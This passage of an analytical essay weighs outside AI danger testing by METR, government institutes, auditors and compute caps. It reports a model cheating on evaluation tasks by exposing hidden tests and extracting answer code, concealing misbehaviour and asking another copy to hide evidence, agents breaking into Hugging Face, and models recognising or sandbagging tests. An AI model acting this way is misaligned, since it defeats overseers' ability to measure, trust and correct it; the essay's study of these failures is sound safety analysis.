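Leicht wants testing to continue, but he wants each set of results to lead to a plain recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He also wants evaluators, or some neutral body, to say whether a result concerns the present model or future ones. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, has gone further, writing that "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us". She thinks findings have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim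 Babcock replied that tests also help experts understand what is happening.

METR has since moved part of the way towards Leicht's proposal by making two clear judgments, though neither was a recommendation about release. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol and automated AI research. The other, made after testing GPT-5.1, was that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. This second judgment also distinguished GPT-5.1 from its likely successors.

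Clearer judgments reduce the risk of false alarms but make it easier to reassure people. A lab would like to quote a statement such as "This model can't yet cause a catastrophe." A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objected that people reassured by such statements will later wish someone had pushed them to take AI more seriously. That is a bad reason to withhold a true finding, as the commenter partly admitted. An evaluator that published only frightening results would soon lose the trust that makes its warnings useful.

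### Voluntary testing instead of law

Many critics think the greatest harm is political, because lawmakers may feel less need to require checks if labs appear to be checking themselves responsibly.

Industry has argued this way. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and endorsed voluntary frameworks instead. The AI Now Institute quoted the remark in a 2023 critique of algorithmic audits, which it said "take focus away from more structural responses". The critique was mainly about audits for bias and similar harms, but the same political argument applies to testing for danger.

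In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025) asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Under the second option, a voluntary testing agreement would have replaced obligations under state law. The letter gives critics good evidence of a lab's intentions, though the tester was a government body and not a nonprofit like METR.

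Experiments in another field suggest that the strategy can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. A 2017 version of the paper reported the effect only when nearly every company joined.

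If this carries over to AI, it is awkward for METR, because supporters of outside testing want every leading lab to accept it, and support for regulation fell most in the experiments when every company took part. The analogy is imperfect, since a company that voluntarily cuts pollution has reduced at least some of the harm, while one that lets METR test its model may not have changed anything. People might therefore find testing less satisfying than voluntary pollution cuts, or they might not notice the difference.

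Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that policymakers often talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. Experts set technical standards by reaching agreement through a recognised body, whereas an evaluation may come from the company selling the model. Abdu and Jacobs argue that treating the two alike moves authority from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in areas such as consumer protection and civil rights to AI experts. A danger test can show legislators whether a model helps with hacking, but not how much risk the public should accept, and AI experts have no special claim to decide that.

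*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* also argues that labs should have to show that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. It objects that evaluators instead let development go ahead until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, which leaves the burden of proof with the public. A commenter replied that the public already bears this burden wherever no law says otherwise, and that drug regulation took decades to reverse it. The United States didn't make manufacturers prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it until 1962, after a disaster and building on earlier laws. This history seems right. Evaluators didn't create the present burden of proof, though they may make people more comfortable with it.

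The essay overstates its case when it says no regulation requires outside audits or action on their results. Commenters pointed to laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and to the European code, which calls for outside evaluation of the gravest risks. These laws vary widely in strength, but legislators passed them while voluntary testing was growing. Lehane's letter did not exempt OpenAI from California law. By May 2026, the company was publishing a framework to explain how its practices met the state's requirements (OpenAI, 2026). CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* reported that the company now wanted states to pass similar rules that Congress could later adopt nationally.

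At least one lab has tried to use voluntary testing in place of law, but it is much harder to show that such attempts have worked. Critics can argue that the laws would have been stricter without the appearance of responsible testing. That may be true, but some people who took part in these debates say they saw almost no political support for slowing AI immediately, and more for rules built around tests.

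Voluntary testing may instead have shaped what the law requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a proposal to make labs submit new models to CAISI before release. CAISI couldn't have blocked a release, and a lab could have gone ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Testers in the voluntary system can't block a release either. Supporters who hope voluntary testing will become law should worry that legislators will copy its weaknesses too.

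### Where the people went

Finally, critics say testing has taken people and money from better uses. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans built on evaluations and conditional commitments by labs and governments. He thinks those commitments have failed, and that more people should have talked directly to policymakers about the danger of extinction. The ControlAI adviser makes a similar case and recommends ControlAI as an alternative, though ControlAI and the testing groups compete for donors' money.

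Barnes replied that METR had taken very few people from other technical safety work, at first putting the number at two or three. Another commenter listed 14 METR staff who had long been involved in AI safety. Barnes conceded that she had overstated her claim, but argued that most of the 14 hadn't held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. For comparison, she named about 30 experienced safety researchers who had gone to Anthropic. Habryka agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but said he most missed talent in communication and starting organisations, not technical research.

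Barnes has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because anyone worried that safety researchers improve labs' products should worry first about the researchers the labs employ. Habryka's wider point is harder to dismiss, because a person who spends years testing models for danger can't spend those years persuading legislators.

Some of METR's work improves the labs' products. When a METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring agents, Anthropic learned how to improve it. Better monitoring makes agents safer to use, but it also lets a lab use more of them. People who think the labs can still be stopped may count that as a loss, though anyone who expects the labs to continue regardless will probably welcome the testing.

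## The case for testing at a distance, or by governments and other bodies

People who think METR depends too much on the labs may still want outsiders to test AI models, but they disagree about who those outsiders should be. Some want testers to work only with what the public can get. Others would give the job to government institutes or professional auditors. Another proposal, which entered the debate in autumn 2026, would limit the computing power that labs may use for research. Enforcing that limit would not require testing models for danger.

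Each proposal is meant to free the evaluator from having to stay on good terms with the lab. As of late 2026, government testing and professional audit had not yet done so, because both still depended mostly on labs agreeing to take part.

### Testing only public models

METR has itself tested a model at a distance. In February 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used a copy of the model that another company hosted. METR found that V3's dangerous autonomous abilities were about equal to those of the older of two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and weaker than those of OpenAI's o1.

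A month later METR tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. R1 did only slightly better than V3, and METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed it roughly level with the best models of September 2024. In June METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models by much the same method and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as leading models from late 2024. Governments want to know how far Chinese labs are behind American ones, and METR could estimate this without asking DeepSeek for anything.

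Working at a distance limits a tester least when the tester can download the model. The tester can then retrain it, remove its refusals and read all of its reasoning, which is more than ARC Evals could do with GPT-4 in 2023. But the leading American labs keep the weights of their best models private. To test one of those models from a distance, a tester must use a customer account, which the company can close, and often sees only a summary of the model's reasoning.

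The DeepSeek reports also relied on comparisons. METR could say that V3 was no more dangerous than existing models because it knew how o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its work on both as partnerships with their makers. This slightly supports the case for working closely with developers, though METR could have measured both models as an ordinary customer once they were public.

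Testers who don't need a lab's cooperation are also freer to rank labs against each other. A group with customer accounts could give every leading public model the same tasks and publish how often each one cheated. Such a ranking would help businesses choose an agent and help legislators see which companies were being careless. METR tried to avoid inviting such comparisons in its four-company assessment.

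However, no test of public models could have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during the company's internal tests. Testers at a distance also can't examine unreleased models or the labs' private records of training, reasoning and internal incidents.

### Britain's institute

A government tester could in principle have both distance and access. Britain's AI Security Institute has access, but gets it the same way METR does. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

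The institute has done well within those limits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting first-rate engineers despite paying them less than companies do. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software.

In September 2026 the institute lost its early access for a while, after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason, "because they're American companies".

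The administration dropped the request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so a 17-day gap could easily take up the whole period in which outsiders examine a model before release.

The White House may not be the reason for every refusal, either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

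The British institute therefore needs the goodwill of the labs and, in practice, of a foreign government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think that because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower, it could act as an honest broker on technical questions that the United States and China would not trust each other to settle. It can also speak in public. It publishes a report on trends in frontier AI, and in late November its directors posted a letter to the Prime Minister on its website. But it is part of a government department, and ministers can change its mandate.

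### The American centre

The US government's testing centre has had a much worse year. It was recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In six months, METR's donors committed seven times the US centre's annual funding. In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

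The centre has also stopped publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told it to stop. By August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, in which case the centre would do more testing and the public would still hear nothing about it.

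Beth Barnes had argued that nonprofits might outlast government institutes because a new administration could close the institutes. The US government instead kept its centre open but stopped it from publishing, which is harder for the public to notice than a closure.

The administration also has a newer, voluntary testing programme that measures how good models are at hacking. When the White House announced in August that the details were final, an official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as a working method of attack, but not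 the whole test plan. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting what AI produces on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and accepting the results of a secret government test would require the same kind of faith.

The US government has power over AI companies that no nonprofit has. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and that Anthropic disabled both for all customers. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not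 approve releases. But a government that decides who may use a new model could also decide who may test it, and nonprofits would have no obvious way to object.

The testing centre has none of this power, and the government has not always used it lawfully. In August a federal judge called several of its actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). If a government tester published a damning report on Anthropic's models, many readers would wonder whether the findings reflected the models or the dispute. They might also suspect favouritism in a kind report on a company the president liked.

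The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards, and supporters of government testing want something similar for AI. The comparison works well for released models. But an AI agent can break into another company while its makers are still testing it, whereas a new car does little damage before it leaves the factory. To prevent such accidents, an agency would need the right to inspect the lab, which neither the British nor the American testers have.

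OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. People who favour government testing have reason to welcome this, but OpenAI also wanted an agreement with the centre to count as compliance with California's rules.

### Professional audit

Miles Brundage and AVERI, the institute he founded, want auditors to examine AI companies roughly as accountants examine company books. Brundage (2026) developed the idea in *Frontier AI Auditing* with many co-authors, including some from UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, and from an AI insurance company.

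The proposal grades each audit by how much confidence it can support. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed these grades, called AI Assurance Levels, which run from baseline transparency to "treaty-grade verification". "Treaty-grade" implies evidence good enough for rival governments to rely on. A chart in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* shows auditors getting more access and making more comprehensive assessments at higher levels.

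Assurance levels would help with a problem that METR's critics have identified. When OpenAI writes that METR added "validation", readers can't tell whether METR spent a week with the public model or a month inside the company. Requiring OpenAI to state an assurance level would give them a rough idea. METR's DeepSeek tests would presumably rank near the bottom of the scale, and its work on GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat higher.

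Brundage also wants audits to cover the whole company and not just individual models. That makes sense, because much of the danger depends on how well a company secures its models, whether anyone monitors its internal agents, and what staff do when something goes wrong. An auditor can check many of these things even if the science of danger tests is immature. The AI Security Institute once judged that no independent test could certify a model as safe, but an auditor can still find out whether a lab ran the tests it promised.

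Companies may try to cheat, which Rozenshtein and Brundage call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI company could show auditors a better-behaved model than the one it uses, or a model could recognise the test by itself. To catch either, an auditor would need to see more than the company chose to hand over. The highest assurance levels would therefore require closer involvement with a lab than METR has usually had. An auditor who kept away could offer only the weakest assurance, so supporters of distance who favour auditors are in effect asking for auditors with stronger rights.

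It's less clear why a lab would agree. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), Brundage expects much of the pressure to come from insurers and AI companies themselves, not only from regulation. An insurer that has to pay when an agent wrecks a customer's database has good reason to want an accurate audit. But an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. A catastrophe that killed a million people might cost it no more than a very bad data breach, so insurers have little reason to pay for checks on the largest dangers, which are the ones METR mainly studies. Laws requiring audits could fill that gap.

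Auditors would also need an income. AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, much as METR does. Commercial auditors would probably charge the companies they audited, which would give them the same incentive to be lenient that Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a partial remedy for Britain. The AI Security Institute would help set the requirements for assurance firms, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. An auditor that approved bad work would then risk its certificate as well as its reputation. But the British government has estimated that the country's assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and a government that wants that growth will be tempted to certify firms leniently.

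### Limits on computing

A cap on computing would avoid most of the arguments about testers, because a regulator could enforce it without knowing how dangerous any particular model was. The amount of computing in a piece of work is easy to estimate:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the number of operations each chip can do per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and $t$ is the time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% of full speed for 30 days, do about $10^{25}$ operations. A regulator could check a lab's figures against the lab's chip purchases, electricity use and data centre logs.

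A model can deliberately do badly on a danger test, but it can't change how many chips its developer bought. A cap on chips would also avoid arguments about whether the tester had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and it could apply before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

Capping *research* computing would be harder. Labs can use the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a lab near its limit would be tempted to report an experiment as serving customers. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, information that labs guard as closely as their models. The cap would also restrict safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give labs a reason to call more of their work safety research.

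Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better prompting and tools can substitute for a good deal of training, so a lab could stay under a cap on computing power and still build much more capable agents every year. The regulator would then have to keep lowering the cap.

Someone also has to choose the limit on how much computing can be used to train a model. METR's supporters can argue that this requires the kind of evidence METR collects, because a legislator can't sensibly pick a limit without some idea of what models trained with that much computing can do. Supporters of a cap can answer that they would rather set it too low on little evidence than wait for a frightening test result. That is reasonable for anyone who thinks a single failure could be irreversible. But a cap needs a government willing to pass the law, and nonprofits' work can't substitute for that.

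### How the options compare

The table describes each approach as it stood in late 2026. Audit and computing caps were still mostly proposals, so their entries are partly guesses.

| | Access | Skill | Speed | Legal power | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit working closely with a lab | Unreleased models and some internal records, if the lab agrees | High, but few staff | Can start before release | None | Depends on the agreement |
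| Public models only | What any customer or downloader gets | As good as the tester | Starts after release | None | Nearly complete |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, if the lab agrees; secret information about threats | High in Britain, stretched in the US | Can start before release, unless politics interferes | None to demand models; other agencies have some | Good in Britain, poor in the US |
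| Professional audit | Rises with the assurance level | Unproven | Probably slow | None without a law | Depends on the contract or law |
| Cap on research computing | Chips, electricity and logs | Needs hardware experts more than model testers | Applies before training | Needs a law | Depends on the law |

People who favour working closely with companies can point out that none of these bodies yet has a right to see what METR sees. If METR withdrew, the British institute would still depend on the same companies to grant it access voluntarily, and the American centre might not publish what it learned. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes its joint projects with companies as ones "the public might rely on to understand risks", and the public in the United States has few other sources of information about unreleased models.

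That is a strong argument against abolishing close testing, but a weaker one against doing more testing at a distance. METR's three reports without company involvement all date from the first half of 2025. All four model reports it listed between then and September 2026 were partnerships, though the list leaves out smaller pieces of work such as its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4. METR may have had good reasons for this, since the most capable models come from the labs it works with. Still, it has few staff, and working on a lab's private questions leaves them less time for tests that need nobody's permission.

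Funders could use each kind of testing to check the other. They could pay a group with no ties to the labs to repeat each close evaluation after release, using only the public model and the same tasks. If the results differed by much, the evaluators would have to explain whether the cause was private access, a change to the model or a mistake. This wouldn't reveal anything about a lab's internal agents, but it would give outsiders a way to catch an evaluator who had become too lenient, and it wouldn't require the lab's consent.

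## What a danger test can and cannot show

If a model does something dangerous in a test, we know it is capable of it. But no matter who runs the test, a clean result doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the tester may have missed something. A lab that advertises a clean result as proof of safety can therefore mislead people even if the test was honest and competent.

A model passes a danger test when the tester finds nothing dangerous, which usually means the model did badly at the tasks. The tester then has to consider whether the model would have done much better with better tools, or did badly on purpose, questions a teacher rarely has to ask about a student who fails an exam.

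### Why a pass proves so little

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Their best example comes from hacking. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, without retraining it. The model exploited 71% of the bugs on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

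Testers have no principled way to know when they have found the most a model can do, and they have little time to try. METR's standard evaluation takes a week or two, while thousands of users have months after a release to find a better scaffold.

A tester can also choose the wrong tasks. METR's time horizon comes mostly from software work, and METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A model could also be far better than expected at something nobody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genetic data, that spots biological threats human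 experts have missed, so no examiner could have written a question about them.

Testers may miss some of a model's abilities, and how much this matters depends on who might do the harm. If people might misuse the model, testers only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities. They can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a hostile state, and testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model. If the model might act on its own, outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the model may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is.

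Labs also use a passed danger test to justify further training. They expect a milder "precursor" ability to appear before the dangerous one, so if a model lacks the precursor, they reason that they can train it somewhat further. This works only if the gap between the two abilities is longer than the gap between tests, so that a test can detect the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. It could also fail if a new training method or scaffold produces both abilities at once.

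### A calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, that a test catches half of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 50 of the dangerous models and lets the other 50 pass. It wrongly flags 45 of the safe models and lets 855 pass. So 905 models pass, and 50 of those are dangerous:

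$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.050}{0.905} \approx 5.5\%$$

A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5.5%, which is useful but still leaves a substantial risk. A flag changes the estimate much more, raising the chance from 10% to about 53%, because 50 of the 95 models the test flags are dangerous.

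The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 1.2%. If it caught 10%, a pass would barely change that chance, lowering it only to 9.5%. Nobody knows the real catch rate of a danger test. To measure it, a tester would need models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way.

Two passes on independent tests, each as good as the first, would bring the chance down to about 3%. But if an outside evaluator uses the same scaffold as the lab's own testers and similar tasks, it will probably miss a dangerous model that the lab missed. An outside test is therefore most useful when it does something the lab didn't.

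The 5% of false alarms also matters. A tester who watches a model build a working exploit can be almost certain that the model is able to do it. Misbehaviour in an artificial scenario is easier to dispute, because the model may have misbehaved only because of the scenario.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the AI Security Institute, measured how well twelve models could tell a test from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models up to five questions about each. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to affect anyone in the real world.

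Each score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Even this measurement had an elicitation problem, because different models did best with different questions. Using one fixed set could understate a model's score by as much as 0.08, which is most of the gap between some weaker models and some stronger ones.

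A model that recognises a test when asked about it might not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it did. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Some evidence suggests that recognition does affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed after researchers altered its internal signals about whether it was in a test.

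During a test, a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or it might hide an ability. It might also behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real, and the result would be a false alarm.

The worst case for a danger test is a model that deliberately hides its abilities, because hiding lowers the chance of detection most for the models people have most reason to fear. Testers can try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model on the task. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where humans can supply examples, such as known security flaws. It can't work for an ability that no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

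Testers can also make their tests more realistic. Li and colleagues had to collect their examples of real use from public sources, which may not resemble what any one company's customers do. A lab has records of how its own customers use its models. This is one of the better arguments for testing with a lab's cooperation, though the lab would have to be willing to share those records or run the comparison itself.

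### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem, because the model often got the right answers by cheating. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods to get a better score. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same scaffold.

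METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. METR therefore had to decide whether to count a task that the model "solved" by cheating as a success or a failure, and the choice greatly changed the estimate.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
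| Discard those attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Counting the cheating as failure adds failures to the data, so the curve drops to one half sooner. Counting it as success keeps the curve high beyond the range where the tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. With little data to constrain the curve at the long end, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

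None of the three ways of counting cheating is right, and METR considered none of the resulting figures robust. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, could be too low. It might also have failed, so the 270-hour figure, which counts cheating as success, could be far too high. eWEEK (2026), a technology news site, pointed out that the result doesn't establish that the model can reliably do 270 hours of human work. METR also thinks that the tester's choices, such as the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task, can affect how often a model cheats.

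METR still ruled out fully automated AI research. It relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work.

I think the conclusion was reasonable, partly because it didn't depend on a precise number. Running a lab's research without people takes more than finishing long coding tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier.

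But METR's own measurement did little to support the conclusion. Most of the support came from OpenAI, whose model was being tested, and from the assumption that this model was roughly in line with earlier ones. Comparison with earlier models is least useful for judging a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind a danger test most needs to catch. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication.

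The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, because the company would then probably notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

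A sceptic could object that, on this view, no result would ever count as good news. METR answers that a test before release can't show whether training has made models better behaved or just better at hiding bad behaviour. An evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to find out.

### Abilities are outgrowing the tests

The problem with Sol was partly cheating and partly that METR had been running out of hard tasks for months. In January it expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but acknowledged that few were difficult enough for the latest models (METR, 2026).

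The effect on METR's measurements was clear by March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. Because this forecast aged so quickly, there is reason for caution in judging a new model by the trend.

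The tasks' human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for tasks that humans failed, or that only a few humans attempted. The speed of progress hardly changed, with the doubling time for horizons moving by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

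Two tenfold increases in a model's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's chart is thus better evidence about the general pace of AI than about any particular model, which limits its use in deciding whether to release a given model.

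In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

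A program can check whether code works, but a person has to read a proposed evaluation to judge whether it's good. That takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

GPT-4's agents failed their tests in 2023, which was decent evidence that they couldn't copy themselves across the internet. A model that completes nearly every task gives the tester no such evidence, even if it is harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests that they could not rule out a higher danger level. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague, and they said no. They may have been right, but outside testing was supposed to improve on the opinion of a lab's own staff.

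### Danger before release

Even a perfect test before release can come too late. In January 2025, METR argued against relying on such tests by contrasting AI with cars, toys and medicines. Testing those products before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful model can endanger the public before the company releases it.

Someone could steal a trained model even if nobody uses it, so withdrawing it from the public doesn't remove the risk. Employees could also misuse it in secret, or the model itself, working as an agent inside the company, could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR noted that this last danger could arise even during training, when there may be no finished model to test.

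A good test result just before release covers only part of the danger, mainly what outsiders might do with the model. METR wanted labs to test for dangerous abilities before staff used a model widely, to forecast what the next model could do, and to secure a model against theft before building a stronger one. The attack on Hugging Face later provided a real example for this argument.

### What an evaluator can properly say

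When a model passes a danger test, the evaluator can say that it tested a particular version of the model, with certain tools, for a certain time, and did not find a certain ability. It can't say that the model is safe, and it should name the dangers it didn't look for and state when its conclusion expires.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast low risk over six months but stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment or the risk of misuse, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also left out sabotage of the lab by its own AI, because a convincing judgment might have required much deeper work with the developer. A lab that quoted only the words "low risk" would misrepresent the report.

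I would also include the evaluator's own estimate of the catch rate. An evaluator that wrote "we think we would have found this ability about half the time" would be guessing, but readers could then do the calculation themselves. At present, most readers have to guess the rate from far less information.

Defenders of testing accept much of this. METR called testing before release probably necessary but insufficient, and thought it could prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking. Evaluators also combine tests with other evidence. METR, for example, based its view of Sol partly on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's account of internal incidents. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who oppose relying on tests as the main safeguard, think tests advance the science and give governments common facts to debate.

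The defenders' best reply is that critics look only at the passes. In the invented example, a pass is weak evidence of safety, but the test still catches 50 of the 100 dangerous models, and it would be foolish to stop testing because it misses the other 50. This is a strong argument for running danger tests, but it doesn't justify advertising the passes. It also assumes that the lab acts when a test flags a dangerous model.

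## Whether outside findings have changed what labs do

Outside evaluators have persuaded labs to rewrite risk reports and improve some of their tests. No public case shows an outside finding delaying or stopping a model's release.

These four effects protect people to very different degrees. A better risk report gives readers a more accurate picture of a model that may already be in use. Fixing a fault improves the model, its safeguards or the tests. A delay gives everyone more time to find faults, and a cancelled release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, though the lab may still use it internally. As of late 2026, the public evidence was as follows.

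| Effect | Has a public case shown an outside evaluator causing it? |
|---|---|
| Changing a document | Yes, several times |
| Fixing a fault | Yes for faults in a lab's tests; unclear for dangerous behaviour in a model |
| Delaying a release | No |
| Stopping a release | No, though OpenAI cancelled one after its own tests |

### Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

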